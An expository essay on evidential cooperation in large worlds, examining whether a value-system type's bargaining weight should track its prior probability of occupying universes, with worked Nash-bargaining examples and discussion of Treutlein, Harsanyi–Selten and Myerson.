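# Ex ante fairness and anthropic reasoning: should bargaining weight track how many universes or copies a type occupies?

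## Bargaining between agents in different universes

In bargaining theory, a bargaining weight is a number that sets how much one party's gains count when several parties settle on a compromise. Economists usually tie these weights to patience or to the power to make proposals. A small literature on the border of game theory and philosophy considers parties that live in different universes and can never communicate, but may still have reason to further one another's goals. Some kinds of agent may occupy many more of those universes than others. Whether their goals should therefore count for more is an open question that involves theories of fairness and anthropic reasoning (reasoning about one's own place among possible observers) as well as bargaining theory.

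### Cooperation without contact

The idea behind such compromises is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is cooperation between similar agents who cannot interact but whose choices are evidence of each other's choices. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) sets it out in detail under an older name, multiverse-wide superrationality.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with identical source code, each program can output either "cooperate", which adds 3 points to the other's score, or "defect", which adds 1 point to its own. Defecting earns a program one point more than cooperating whatever the other does, so in the textbook analysis both defect and get one point each. But identical code running on identical input gives identical output, so the only possible results are three points each and one point each. An agent that knows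 this, and treats its own choice as evidence of its twin's, will cooperate.

Evidential decision theory is the view that agents should pick the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on their picking it. Under causal decision theory, only what an act brings about counts, so defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is right even against a twin. Philosophers still disagree about this, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal verdict on the dilemma. ECL needs the evidential answer, or something close to it.

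In ECL, agents also have to bargain without inspecting each other, relying only on the belief that others reason much as they do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a different route to cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which programs read each other's source code before they act.

Agents can be similar in this way without being identical. Oesterheld adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty players, all known to think alike about such puzzles, each choose between adding $2 to every other player's payoff and adding $5 to their own. Each player gets $38 if all twenty cooperate and $5 if all defect. A player who expects the others to reason the same way and reach the same choice has a strong reason to cooperate, even though the players are not copies of one another.

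Oesterheld then carries the argument over to a very large world. A universe, in this setting, is any region that cannot causally affect the others, whether it is a remote part of space or a branch of a quantum multiverse. Given enough universes, some will contain agents who reason alike, want different things, and care about what happens outside their own region. Suppose one civilisation cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it at home. With its next effort it can do 1 unit of good by its own lights, or 100 units by the lights of agents elsewhere who value art and science. Somewhere else a civilisation of art lovers has run out of easy improvements in art and has plenty of suffering it could relieve cheaply. If each takes the second option, both value systems come out far ahead. (How strongly agents with different goals really correlate is disputed. For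 now, suppose they correlate enough.)

### Many compromises beat none

In a symmetrical case like the twenty-player game, it is obvious what cooperating involves, but most cases are asymmetrical, and the agents have to work out which compromise to cooperate on. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game in which three players can send each other cake but cannot talk. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and owns one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and owns three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and owns one strawberry cake.

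If a unit of the less-liked flavour is worth 1 to each player, the three start with utilities of 3, 3 and 1. One redistribution of the cakes gives player 1 three vanilla, player 2 one strawberry and player 3 one of each, for utilities of 6, 4 and 2. Another gives player 1 two vanilla, player 2 one strawberry and player 3 the rest, for utilities of 4, 4 and 3. Everybody prefers either to no exchange, but player 1 prefers the first and player 3 the second. There are also infinitely many other options, because players can cut the cakes. Player 1 cannot infer which of these divisions the others have in mind just from knowing that they think alike.

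For this reason, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem. Treutlein concedes that no actual bargaining takes place, because nobody makes or refuses an offer; each agent only forms beliefs about what others do, given what it does itself. The agents must still reach the same compromise. Treutlein hopes that a solution that follows from a few plausible principles can act as a focal point, an option that people who cannot communicate pick because each expects the others to pick it.

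### A case with two types

The following example is from Treutlein, with labels added for concreteness. There are a great many universes, each with one civilisation that has one unit of resources. The civilisations come in two types. A *type* is a kind of agent, defined by its values, options and information, and many agents can share one type. Type 1 values art and type 2 values knowledge, regardless of which universe the good is in. Either type can produce both goods, with diminishing returns. Spending a share *s* of a civilisation's resources on a good yields √*s* units of utility, so an even split yields about 0.71 units from each good rather than 0.5.

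Before anyone learns their own type, each player has *prior probabilities* p(1) = 3/4 of being type 1 and p(2) = 1/4 of being type 2. All players start with these priors and differ only in what they learn later, an assumption game theorists call a *common prior*. Each player then learns only its own type. The probability that an agent of type t now assigns to another player being type t′ is its *posterior belief*, p(t′|t). In this example each universe's type is drawn independently, so learning one's own type reveals nothing about the others, and agents of both types still assign probability 3/4 to any other player being type 1.

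A player's posterior about other players' types can differ from the prior. Suppose that the two types are equally likely at the outset but that universes tend to resemble one another. A player who turns out to be type 1 may then assign probability 3/4 to another player being type 1, while a player of type 2 assigns that only 1/4, although both began at 1/2. This difference reduces the gains from trade. In Treutlein's calculation for this kind of case, with the same diminishing returns, the best symmetrical compromise improves on no compromise by about 41 per cent when everyone's posterior is an even split, but by only about 5 per cent when each type assigns 3/4 to its own kind. Agents who are certain that all others share their type gain nothing, because they have nobody to trade with.

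In the independent case, with 3/4 and 1/4, if each civilisation spends everything on its own goal, type 1 can expect an average of 0.75 units of art per universe and type 2 can expect 0.25 units of knowledge. The pair (0.75, 0.25) is the *disagreement point*, the expected utilities without a compromise. The *feasible set* contains all combinations of expected utilities that the players can bring about together. Here it is a quarter of a disc with radius 1, because if all civilisations divide their resources in the same way, the squares of the two utilities add up to at most 1. The compromises worth considering lie on the disc's edge, where neither type can gain unless the other loses. They run from (0.97, 0.25), where type 1 takes the whole benefit, to (0.75, 0.66), where type 2 does. Every point strictly between those two is better for both types than no compromise.

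### Treutlein's general model

The full model has *n* players in *n* universes. Treutlein thinks of the players as vessels that any of the types might inhabit, so that nothing distinguishes one universe from another except the type it holds. The players know how many universes there are. They also know the common prior, and each of them knows its own type. Utilities add up across universes: what one civilisation contributes to a goal does not depend on what happens anywhere else. A player of type t then has the expected utility

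$$EU_t = \alpha_{t,t} + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t'\mid t)\,\alpha_{t',t}$$

where $\alpha_{t',t}$ is the utility that a player of type t′ produces, in its own universe, for the values of type t. The first term is the player's own contribution and the sum covers everyone else's. With many universes the first term hardly matters, and dividing the rest by *n* − 1 gives the averages in the art and knowledge example.

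Several of these assumptions are there to keep the mathematics manageable. Additivity fits someone who wants to maximize total happiness across all universes, but excludes someone who cares about average happiness, because one universe's effect on the average depends on the others. The number of players is finite, though Treutlein thinks an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL. Treutlein is also unsure how much of the analysis would still hold without a common prior.

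In the model, a type's utility measures how well its value system fares across all universes, not the private welfare of any one civilisation. Two type 1 civilisations in universes that never interact both want more art everywhere, so any outcome is equally good for both. All members of a type therefore share a single payoff. If type 1 holds 750 of 1,000 universes, there are 750 agents who want art, but a single quantity, x₁, measures how well all of them are doing, and they do not have to divide it among themselves.

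### Nash's solution and its exponents

The standard way to pick one point from the feasible set is the *Nash bargaining solution*, from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). It is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

Nash illustrated his bargaining solution with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities that Nash stipulates, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise their sum from 17 to 18 but lower their product to 56. The sum is a poor guide because a utility function has no natural unit. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would describe the same preferences but could change which bargain has the largest sum. It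 would also double every product, so the bargains' ranking by product would stay the same.

Nash derived the product rule from a few conditions. The solution must not pass over an outcome that both parties prefer. It must not change when options that the parties would not have chosen anyway drop out. And if the feasible set looks the same from both sides, the parties must gain equally, a condition that Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. Without that last condition, a whole family of solutions remains. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, trace this family to work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972, with a simpler derivation by Ehud Kalai in 1977. For types, its members maximise

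$$\prod_t (x_t - d_t)^{v_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the expected utility of type t under the compromise, $d_t$ is its expected utility at the disagreement point, and the exponents $v_t$ are the *bargaining weights*, which are never negative and sum to 1. Equal exponents give back Nash's original solution.

A larger exponent makes a proportional change in that type's gain count for more. With exponents of 3/4 and 1/4, raising type 1's gain by 1 per cent does as much for the product as raising type 2's gain by 3 per cent, so the solution moves along the edge of the feasible set towards type 1 until no further exchange at that rate is worthwhile. With equal exponents the rate is one for one. In the art and knowledge example the results are these:

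| Arrangement | Share of resources spent on art | Type 1's utility | Type 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | all by type 1, none by type 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Exponents 1/2 and 1/2 | 77% by everyone | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Exponents 3/4 and 1/4 | 85% by everyone | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Changing the exponents raises type 1's gain over the disagreement point from about 0.13 to 0.17 and cuts type 2's from about 0.23 to 0.14. The solution never leaves a type below its disagreement point, however unequal the exponents are, so the exponents only affect how the types divide the benefit of cooperating.

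"Giving a type twice the weight" can mean doubling its exponent or doubling its *utility coefficient*, which are different changes. Utility coefficients are the multipliers in the weighted sum of the types' utilities that a civilisation would maximise when deciding how to spend its resources at home. Treutlein proves that when the feasible sets have smooth edges, all players must maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without loss to someone else. Each coefficient is proportional to the type's exponent divided by its gain. In the example, exponents of 3 to 1 give coefficients of about 2.4 to 1, and equal exponents give about 1.8 to 1. Expressing a utility function in different units changes the coefficients but not the exponents.

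In ordinary bargaining, the exponents reflect features of the parties or the procedure. Anbarci and Sun review models in which chance picks one party in each round to make a proposal and talks may break down after a refusal. As the risk of breakdown shrinks, the result approaches the weighted Nash solution, with each party's chance of proposing as its exponent. In other models, the exponents reflect how patient the parties are. Anbarci and Sun's own derivation compares the bargain with a lottery over who gets to dictate terms. Each party must do at least as well as it would in a lottery where its chance of winning equals its exponent. In the example, a lottery that type 1 wins with probability 3/4 is worth (0.91, 0.35), and the solution with exponents of 3/4 and 1/4 is better for both types.

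Agents in separate universes don't negotiate in rounds, make proposals or lose anything by waiting, so none of these readings carries over directly. The other parts of the model don't supply the exponents either. Posterior beliefs and the civilisations' options determine the feasible set and, once it is clear what each type would do without a compromise, the disagreement point. Through them, the more common type in the example already does better than the rarer one under equal exponents. Treutlein uses prior probabilities as the exponents, following Harsanyi and Selten's *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972), and suggests in passing that this may also be fair, since a likelier type can expect to occupy more universes. That would give the more common type a further advantage.

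## The argument from expected universes to bargaining weight

Treutlein gives the fairness argument for prior weights in one sentence. Treutlein takes the exponents $v_t = p(t)$ from *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* and first justifies them formally, on the ground that relabelling one type as two types with identical options and utilities leaves the bargain unchanged. Treutlein then adds that the exponents "appear reasonable from an ex ante fairness perspective", since a type with a higher prior would occupy more universes in expectation, but notes that other fairness criteria could matter for the weights too. Since nobody negotiates in ECL, the argument has to rest on fairness, not bargaining power.

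The hedge refers to *coalitional stability*. A compromise is stable if no group of players could all do better by leaving it and cooperating among themselves. Treutlein connects this with fairness because without stability, some players might gain a great deal from a compromise to which they contribute very little. A numerous type could be in that position if its civilisations had little to offer anyone else, and stability would then conflict with prior weights. With only two types, though, stability does not determine the weights. In the art and knowledge example, no group of civilisations can improve on a compromise that lies on the edge of the feasible set and benefits both types, whichever exponents produced it.

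### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. In expectation, a type with prior probability p(t) occupies n·p(t) of the n universes.
2. Fairness depends on how things look *ex ante*, before anyone knows their own type.
3. Ex ante, every occupied universe has an equal claim.

Type t therefore holds n·p(t) of n equal claims, which is a share of p(t), and its exponent should be p(t).

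Treutlein's sentence contains the expected number and the ex ante standpoint but not the equal claims. Without equal claims, the fact that one type occupies more universes supports giving it more weight, but not specifically weight proportional to its prior. Exponents proportional to the square root of the prior would also give it more weight, and in the example they would be about 0.63 and 0.37 instead of 0.75 and 0.25.

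The premise about expected numbers follows from the model. For each universe i, let $I_i$ equal 1 if the universe holds type t and 0 if it does not. The expected value of $I_i$ is p(t), and it is the same for every universe because Treutlein's prior does not distinguish between them. The number of universes that type t occupies, $N_t$, is the sum of these indicators, so

$$E[N_t] = E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} E[I_i] = n\,p(t).$$

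The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on one another, so the types of different universes need not be independent. Suppose there are 1,000 universes and p(1) = 3/4. If the types are independent, type 1 will almost certainly occupy between 700 and 800 universes. If all universes are certain to share a single type, type 1 will occupy either all 1,000 or none. The expected number is 750 in both cases. (The proof does take n as fixed, and an uncertain number of universes raises problems of its own.)

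The expected number also depends on what the agents know when they calculate it. In the earlier case, with priors of 1/2 and a posterior of 3/4 for one's own type, each type expects ex ante to occupy 500 of 1,000 universes. At the *interim* stage, when civilisations know only their own type, members of each type expect their type to occupy about 750. These two figures add up to 1,500, although there are only 1,000 universes. From the ex ante standpoint, everyone uses the same numbers.

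It is less clear why agents who already know their type should adopt that standpoint. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade* that an existing agent never profits from honouring a deal it could only have made before it existed. Treutlein's own model uses that standpoint only in part, since it takes the exponents from the prior but evaluates utilities at the interim stage.

The ex ante standpoint also doesn't settle what to count. Oesterheld considers an "original position", in which we choose a compromise without knowing our place in the multiverse or our resources, and finds it reasonable there to give all utility functions equal weight. Type 1 supplies 750 of the 1,000 utility functions if we count one per civilisation, but one of two if we count one per value system. The choice to count universes comes from the equal-claims premise.

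The premise also needs a link to exponents in particular. One way to supply it is to imagine that every universe has its own seat in a Nash bargain, with an exponent of 1/n. Universes of the same type share a single gain, so their factors in the product combine:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{t(i)}-d_{t(i)}\big)^{1/n} = \prod_t (x_t-d_t)^{N_t/n}$$

where t(i) is the type in universe i. Putting the expected number n·p(t) in place of $N_t$ gives each type the exponent p(t).

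Treutlein relies on a similar intuition in a three-player example elsewhere in the paper. Players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, and player 3 has a different one. Without cooperation, each player produces one unit of utility for its own goal. Players 1 and 2 also benefit from each other's unit, so the disagreement point is (2, 2, 1). Cooperation creates one more unit to divide. The Nash solution with equal exponents for the three players gives two thirds of it to the shared goal and one third to player 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives all players the same fraction of the most they could gain, so it splits the unit in half. Treutlein thinks this is wrong because a goal shared by two of the three players gets only half the surplus. Anyone who agrees already accepts something close to the equal-claims premise.

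### Four rules applied to one example

The choice of rule makes a sizeable difference in the art and knowledge example, where the priors are 3/4 and 1/4 and the types are independent. A single civilisation can produce any pair of utilities in a quarter disc of radius 1. Since three quarters of the universes hold type 1 in expectation, type 1 can contribute any point in a quarter disc of radius 3/4 to the average, and type 2 can contribute any point in a quarter disc of radius 1/4. The combined feasible set contains every sum of one point from each. The sum is furthest from the origin when both types choose the same mix of goods, so the combined set is a quarter disc of radius 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. The disagreement point, as before, is (0.75, 0.25).

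To find a weighted Nash solution, it is easiest to maximise the logarithm of the product, $v_1\ln(x_1-0.75)+v_2\ln(x_2-0.25)$. At the best point, a small step along the edge of the disc leaves this unchanged:

$$\frac{v_1}{x_1-0.75}\,dx_1+\frac{v_2}{x_2-0.25}\,dx_2=0.$$

Since $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ on the edge, any such step also satisfies $x_1\,dx_1+x_2\,dx_2=0$. Combining the two conditions gives

$$v_1\,x_2\,(x_2-0.25)=v_2\,x_1\,(x_1-0.75).$$

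With exponents of 3/4 and 1/4, the solution is about (0.922, 0.387), which matches Treutlein's figures of 0.92 and 0.39. With equal exponents, it is about (0.877, 0.481).

Weighted sums are simpler, because on a disc the sum $\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2$ is largest at the edge point in the direction $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ from the origin. Coefficients of 3 to 1 give (3, 1)/√10, or (0.949, 0.316), and equal coefficients give (0.707, 0.707).

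| Rule | Type 1's utility | Type 2's utility | Type 1's gain | Type 2's gain | Gains as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents equal to the priors, 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.39 | +0.17 | +0.14 | 79% and 33% |
| Equal exponents | 0.88 | 0.48 | +0.13 | +0.23 | 58% and 56% |
| Sum with coefficients 3 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | +0.20 | +0.07 | 91% and 16% |
| Unweighted sum | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.04 | +0.46 | −20% and 111% |

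The "largest possible" gain is the most that a type could get without pushing the other below its disagreement point, about 0.22 for type 1 and 0.41 for type 2. Expressing gains relative to this maximum lets us compare the types regardless of the units of their utility functions.

The unweighted sum leaves the common type, type 1, worse off than it would be with no deal. All civilisations split their resources evenly between art and knowledge, and type 1 ends up with 0.71 units of art when it could have had 0.75 by ignoring everybody else. Type 2 gains more than it could under any deal in which type 1 breaks even. Oesterheld describes the same problem with a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. If the compromise gives their preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half of a large fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets very little in return. Type 1 is in the millionaire's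 position because it occupies more universes and so has more resources.

Both types gain from maximising a weighted sum here only if the coefficient on art is between about 1.13 and 3.87 times the coefficient on knowledge. A ratio of 3 to 1 is inside that range, but in general, maximising a weighted sum does not guarantee that everyone gains. Treutlein gives a two-player game in which the players first rescale their utility functions to have equal variance, so that neither function dominates because of its scale, and then maximise the sum. One player gets −1 when it could have had 0 without any compromise.

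### What "three times the weight" means

The calculation also shows where the relation between utility coefficients and exponents comes from. A weighted sum and a weighted Nash product pick the same point on the edge when they trade off small changes there at the same rate, which depends on $\lambda_t$ for the sum and, by the first condition above, on $v_t/(x_t-d_t)$ for the product. So

$$\lambda_t \propto \frac{v_t}{x_t-d_t}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad v_t \propto \lambda_t\,(x_t-d_t).$$

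The second form translates coefficients into exponents. At the point that maximises the sum with coefficients of 3 to 1, type 1's gain is also three times type 2's, so the matching exponents are 9 to 1, or 0.9 and 0.1. Anyone who takes "weight in proportion to expected universes" to refer to coefficients therefore gives the common type an exponent of 0.9, instead of the 0.75 it would get under Treutlein's rule.

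The premises do not determine which reading is right, but there is a good reason to prefer exponents. If we express type 2's utility in units half as large, the sum with coefficients of 3 to 1 is maximised by a different bargain, (0.83, 0.55) in the old units, which gives art about 69 per cent of resources instead of 90. We would need a common unit for one type's interest in art and another's interest in knowledge to apply the fairness argument to coefficients, but not to apply it to exponents.

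### Counting the same universes twice

In the calculation with prior weights, 3/4 is the radius of the set that type 1 can contribute, type 1's utility at the disagreement point, and type 1's exponent. Only the exponent involves a judgement about fairness. The other two describe what a population that is three-quarters type 1 can do, and they already move the bargain towards art. If the two types were equally common, equal exponents would lead everyone to spend half of their resources on art. With priors of 3/4 and 1/4, equal exponents lead everyone to spend 77 per cent on art, so using the priors as exponents too counts the same universes again.

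We can separate the two ways of counting by changing the disagreement point. Suppose, artificially, that nobody would produce anything without a compromise, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The combined feasible set is still a quarter disc, because both types are equally good at producing both goods. (If their abilities differed, the types' numbers would also affect its shape.) The types' numbers can now influence the bargain only through the exponents. The shares of resources that go to art are as follows.

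| Without a compromise | Equal exponents | Exponents equal to the priors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody produces anything | 50% | 75% |
| Each type pursues its own goal | 77% | 85% |

Counting each type's numbers once, in either the exponents or the disagreement point, sends about three quarters of all resources to art. Counting them in both sends 85 per cent. Treutlein's three-player example has the same double counting. Players 1 and 2 begin with twice the utility of player 3 because there are two of them, and then receive twice as much of the surplus for the same reason.

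### What a defender has to add

A defender can reply that the disagreement point records what each type would have had anyway, while the exponents divide what cooperation adds. On that view, equal exponents do not yet give the common type any relevant advantage. They give type 1 about 58 per cent of its largest possible gain and type 2 about 56 per cent, which is nearly even. Prior exponents change these figures to 79 and 33 per cent.

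I think the arithmetic in that reply is right, but it shows that the equal-claims premise is incomplete, because the premise leaves open what the universes have a claim to. If the claim is to the whole outcome, the disagreement point already meets much of it. The defender needs a claim to the surplus, beyond what a type's numbers have already secured for it. That is a stronger principle and needs its own argument. In ordinary bargaining, a rich party keeps its wealth if the talks fail, and few people would take this alone as a reason to give it most of the benefit if they succeed.

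One candidate is an argument from incentives. Oesterheld suggests that a value system's gains should probably be proportional to the resources it invests. Otherwise agents with a common value system have less reason to join, because if others with the same goals are already part of the compromise, one more may add nothing to what those goals receive. In the example, type 1 invests three times as much as type 2, so on the given utility scale this rule would select (0.95, 0.32). That favours the common type even more than prior exponents do.

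However, the argument from incentives fits Treutlein's model badly. The incentive problem only appears when agents of the same type can choose differently, and the model assumes that all civilisations of a type act alike. No type 1 civilisation can therefore stay out while the rest of its type join. If they all stay out, type 1 loses its whole gain, so it has a reason to take part under any positive exponents.

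The small literature on ECL is inconsistent about whether gains should follow numbers. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk that uses an older abbreviation for ECL, outlines how an ideal reasoner might construct a compromise. The reasoner first weights value systems by how common and how influential their supporters are. It then adjusts the weights, using a fair bargaining solution, until every value system receives roughly equal benefits, allowing for how much is usually at stake for each. Numbers help set the starting weights, but the adjustment can cancel their effect on who gains. Elsewhere in the same post, CLR asks for equal benefits "weighted in proportion to how prevalent and powerful the proponents are", which is a different standard and the only one of the two that supports the defender.

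The double-counting objection is also strongest when types are independent, as in the example. The disagreement point depends on posterior beliefs, whereas the exponents depend on the prior, and these can differ. If the priors stay at 3/4 and 1/4 but universes resemble one another enough for type 1 to assign 7/8 to its own kind and type 2 to assign 5/8 to its own, the disagreement point becomes (0.875, 0.625). Type 1 still expects to occupy three times as many universes ex ante, but its disagreement utility is now only 1.4 times type 2's. Because each type expects most other universes to contain its own kind, the disagreement point reflects much less of the difference in numbers. Prior exponents would then account for a difference that the rest of the bargain largely leaves out.

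Much therefore depends on the disagreement point, which here assumes that without a compromise each type would pursue its own goal. Treutlein is not confident that this is the right disagreement point, and constructs a three-player game in which every compromise that leaves everyone at least as well off as this default is unstable, because two of the players can always do better on their own. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against the default. If the correct disagreement point were less sensitive to numbers, equal exponents would give the common type less than they do in the example, leaving more room for a fairness argument to make up the difference.

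## The splitting axiom and the formal case for prior weights

Treutlein's other reason for prior weights comes from a theorem in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, not from an appeal to fairness. Its strength for agents in separate universes therefore depends on whether the theorem's conditions make sense there.

### Two players with private types

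Harsanyi and Selten consider two players who each have private information. For example, a buyer may need the goods urgently or be able to wait, and the seller's costs may be high or low. These are the players' possible types, and each player knows only their own. An outcome is a list of what each type can expect, with one entry for the urgent buyer, one for the patient buyer, and so on. Harsanyi and Selten first work out which lists the players could reach as stable equilibria of a particular bargaining game, then use axioms to choose one.

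Most of the axioms are Nash's, adapted to types, and two are new. In Treutlein's summary, the adapted ones require, among other things, that no type does worse than at the disagreement point and that the names of the players and types make no difference.

- *Splitting.* Replace a type of probability p with two types of probabilities νp and (1 − ν)p, which have the same options and get the same utility as each other in every feasible outcome. Both must then receive what the original type received, and nobody else's utility may change.
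- *Mixing.* If two probability distributions over the same types, with the same feasible set, lead to the same outcome, then any average of the two distributions must lead to it as well.

Only one solution satisfies all of these axioms. It raises each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability and maximises the product over all types of both players.

### Why splitting leads to probabilities

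Suppose that a type's exponent is some function w of its probability. If we split a type of probability p, the two new types have the same gain, so their factors in the Nash product combine into a single factor with exponent w(νp) + w((1 − ν)p). For the outcome to stay the same in every bargain, this has to equal the old exponent:

$$w(\nu p)+w\big((1-\nu)p\big)=w(p).$$

Exponents therefore have to add up in the same way as probabilities, and if they are never negative, they have to be proportional to the probabilities. This rules out the square-root exponents mentioned earlier. If a type with probability 3/4 is split into two equal parts, each part has probability 3/8 and exponent √(3/8). The two exponents add up to about 1.22, while the exponent for the unsplit type is √(3/4), or about 0.87.

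In the art and knowledge example, a shortcut gives the same result. If we split type 1, which has probability 3/4, into three types of probability 1/4 each, we have four equally likely types. Names don't matter, so all four get equal exponents. Three of them want art, so art has three quarters of the total.

If every listed type gets an equal exponent, this kind of relabelling changes the outcome. Suppose half of the art-loving civilisations orbit red stars and half orbit yellow ones, and that this makes no difference to what they want or can do. If we list them as two types, there are three types with an exponent of 1/3 each, and the outcome moves from about (0.88, 0.48) to (0.91, 0.42). The table shows the outcomes when we divide type 1 more finely.

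| Equal types that type 1 is cut into | Outcome with equal exponents | Outcome with prior exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.88, 0.48) | (0.92, 0.39) |
| 2 | (0.91, 0.42) | (0.92, 0.39) |
| 3 | (0.92, 0.39) | (0.92, 0.39) |
| 10 | (0.95, 0.31) | (0.92, 0.39) |

With enough cuts, type 2's gain from the compromise shrinks to almost nothing, although no civilisation has changed. This is a serious defect in a rule that agents are supposed to find independently, because they would also have to agree on how finely to divide the types.

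One repair is to merge all types that always gain equally, then give each resulting type the same exponent. This rule satisfies the splitting axiom but violates Nash's condition that removing unchosen options shouldn't change the choice. Suppose four equally likely types want different things, have four units of utility to divide, and get nothing without a deal. By symmetry, each gets one unit. If we remove every option in which the first three types gain different amounts, that outcome is still available, so it should still be chosen. But the rule now treats the first three as one type with the same exponent as the fourth, so they get 2/3 of a unit each and the fourth gets 2. Exponents equal to the prior probabilities, 3/4 for the merged type and 1/4 for the fourth, would still give everyone one unit.

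Someone who thinks a goal should count once, however many agents share it, could merge only types whose goals are literally the same. That avoids the conflict, but applying the rule requires knowing what the goals are, and the axioms use only utilities and probabilities. The theorem excludes this rule by leaving out that information, without an argument that it is irrelevant to fairness.

Some of the axioms may also suit bargaining better than fairness. *On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem* identifies eight axioms behind the generalised Nash product and argues that several are wrong for arbitration, where an outsider settles the matter. According to the paper, one of them, a guarantee that no type loses, is suitable for a bargain but insufficient for an arbitrated settlement.

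### Possible types and actual populations

Treutlein says that the axiomatisation is "not directly applicable" to the ECL model and that a translation should be possible, but does not attempt one. One obstacle is that Harsanyi and Selten's two players each have their own list of types, whereas all universes in ECL draw from the same list. The exponents also play different roles in the two settings.

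In Harsanyi and Selten's solution, the exponents on each player's types add up to 1. If the buyer is urgent with probability 3/4 and patient with probability 1/4, and the seller has only one type, the exponents are 3/4, 1/4 and 1. The prior divides the buyer's weight between two situations the buyer might be in, but both players have the same total weight. In ECL, the exponents of 3/4 and 1/4 belong to two value systems that compete for the same resources.

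The obvious translation treats each universe as a player, like the seats imagined earlier. Type t then appears *n* times in the product, each time with exponent p(t) and the same gain, which selects the same outcome as including the type once with exponent p(t). If the theorem extends from two players to *n*, this gives Treutlein's rule. But it does so because every universe has the same total weight, which is the equal-claims premise of the fairness argument. Since the formal argument relies on that premise, it can't independently support it.

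The exponents are also harder to justify when the types exist side by side. A buyer who doesn't yet know whether the goods will be urgent has good reason to care more about the likelier case. If the deal turns out badly for the patient buyer, this is a cost that the same person accepted in return for a better deal in the other case. With 1,000 universes and independent types, about 750 will hold type 1 and about 250 will hold type 2. Both populations exist, and the knowledge lovers get nothing that they value out of a better deal for art. (They might have accepted the terms before knowing their type, but that argument relies on the ex ante standpoint, not on the splitting axiom.)

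If all universes were certain to share a single type, only one of the possible types would exist, as with Harsanyi and Selten's buyer. But then there would be no one to trade with. The more certain it is that both types exist in large numbers, the more the prior acts as a population share rather than a probability.

Correlation causes a further problem. De Clippel (2010) reports in *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information* that later work by Weidner reconstructs the theorem for the larger set of outcomes that players can reach through any system of honest reports, and argues that it then holds only if the players' types are independent. The art and knowledge example meets this condition, but universes that tend to resemble one another do not, and prior exponents looked most useful in those cases.

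### Myerson's objection

According to van Damme and Lang's *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022), theorists have used axioms to derive only two solutions for bargaining with private information. One is Harsanyi and Selten's. The other, the neutral bargaining solution from Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984), does not use prior weights.

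Myerson uses three axioms. One is a version of Nash's condition about dropping options. Another, the random-dictatorship axiom, ties the solution to a simple procedure in which chance decides who dictates the terms. The third, *probability invariance*, concerns the prior. As de Clippel explains it, the solution must stay the same if beliefs and utility functions change together in a way that leaves every type's interim preferences unchanged.

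Such changes are possible because probabilities and utilities affect a type's preferences only through their products, as in Treutlein's formula for expected utility. If a case becomes half as likely but its utilities double, its term in the sum stays the same.

Prior-weighted solutions violate this axiom, as a variant of the art and knowledge example shows. In the variant, the two types are equally common, but for any given division of its resources, a type 1 civilisation produces 1.5 times as much of each good as in the original, and a type 2 civilisation produces half as much. Type 1's average contribution per universe still has a maximum of 1/2 × 1.5 = 3/4, and type 2's still has a maximum of 1/2 × 0.5 = 1/4, so the feasible set is the same quarter disc and the disagreement point is still (0.75, 0.25). Neither type has any reason to rank two compromises differently in the two cases, yet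 prior exponents select (0.92, 0.39) in the original and (0.88, 0.48) in the variant. A solution that respects probability invariance must select the same point in both.

The force of this criticism depends on how the probabilities are interpreted. In one standard theory of choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent's beliefs are subjective. If only the agents' preferences determine the probabilities, both descriptions of the example are equally correct, and de Clippel concludes that the Harsanyi–Selten solution is not well defined for such agents. The criticism disappears if the uncertainty is objective. De Clippel also suggests that in social choice, the probabilities could be those of a benevolent third party who doesn't know anyone's type.

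A defender of prior weights in ECL can use the first of these replies. Whether type 1 occupies about 750 of 1,000 universes or about 500 is a fact about the world, and the fairness argument was meant to depend on it. But the prior then has to track the actual number of universes, and a civilisation's confidence that other civilisations share its values is not enough on its own. The defender also has to hold that being three times as numerous creates a claim that being three times as productive does not. Facts about the agents' preferences cannot establish this, because their preferences over compromises are the same in both cases.

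De Clippel also shows that the prior enters the solution through the ex ante sum, which weights each type's utility by its probability. For any bargain, exactly one rescaling of the types' utilities makes the outcome with the highest ex ante sum also divide the gains equally. That outcome is the Harsanyi–Selten solution. The rescaling divides each type's utility by its gain at that outcome. Multiplying by the priors then gives the utility coefficients derived earlier, each proportional to the type's exponent divided by its gain.

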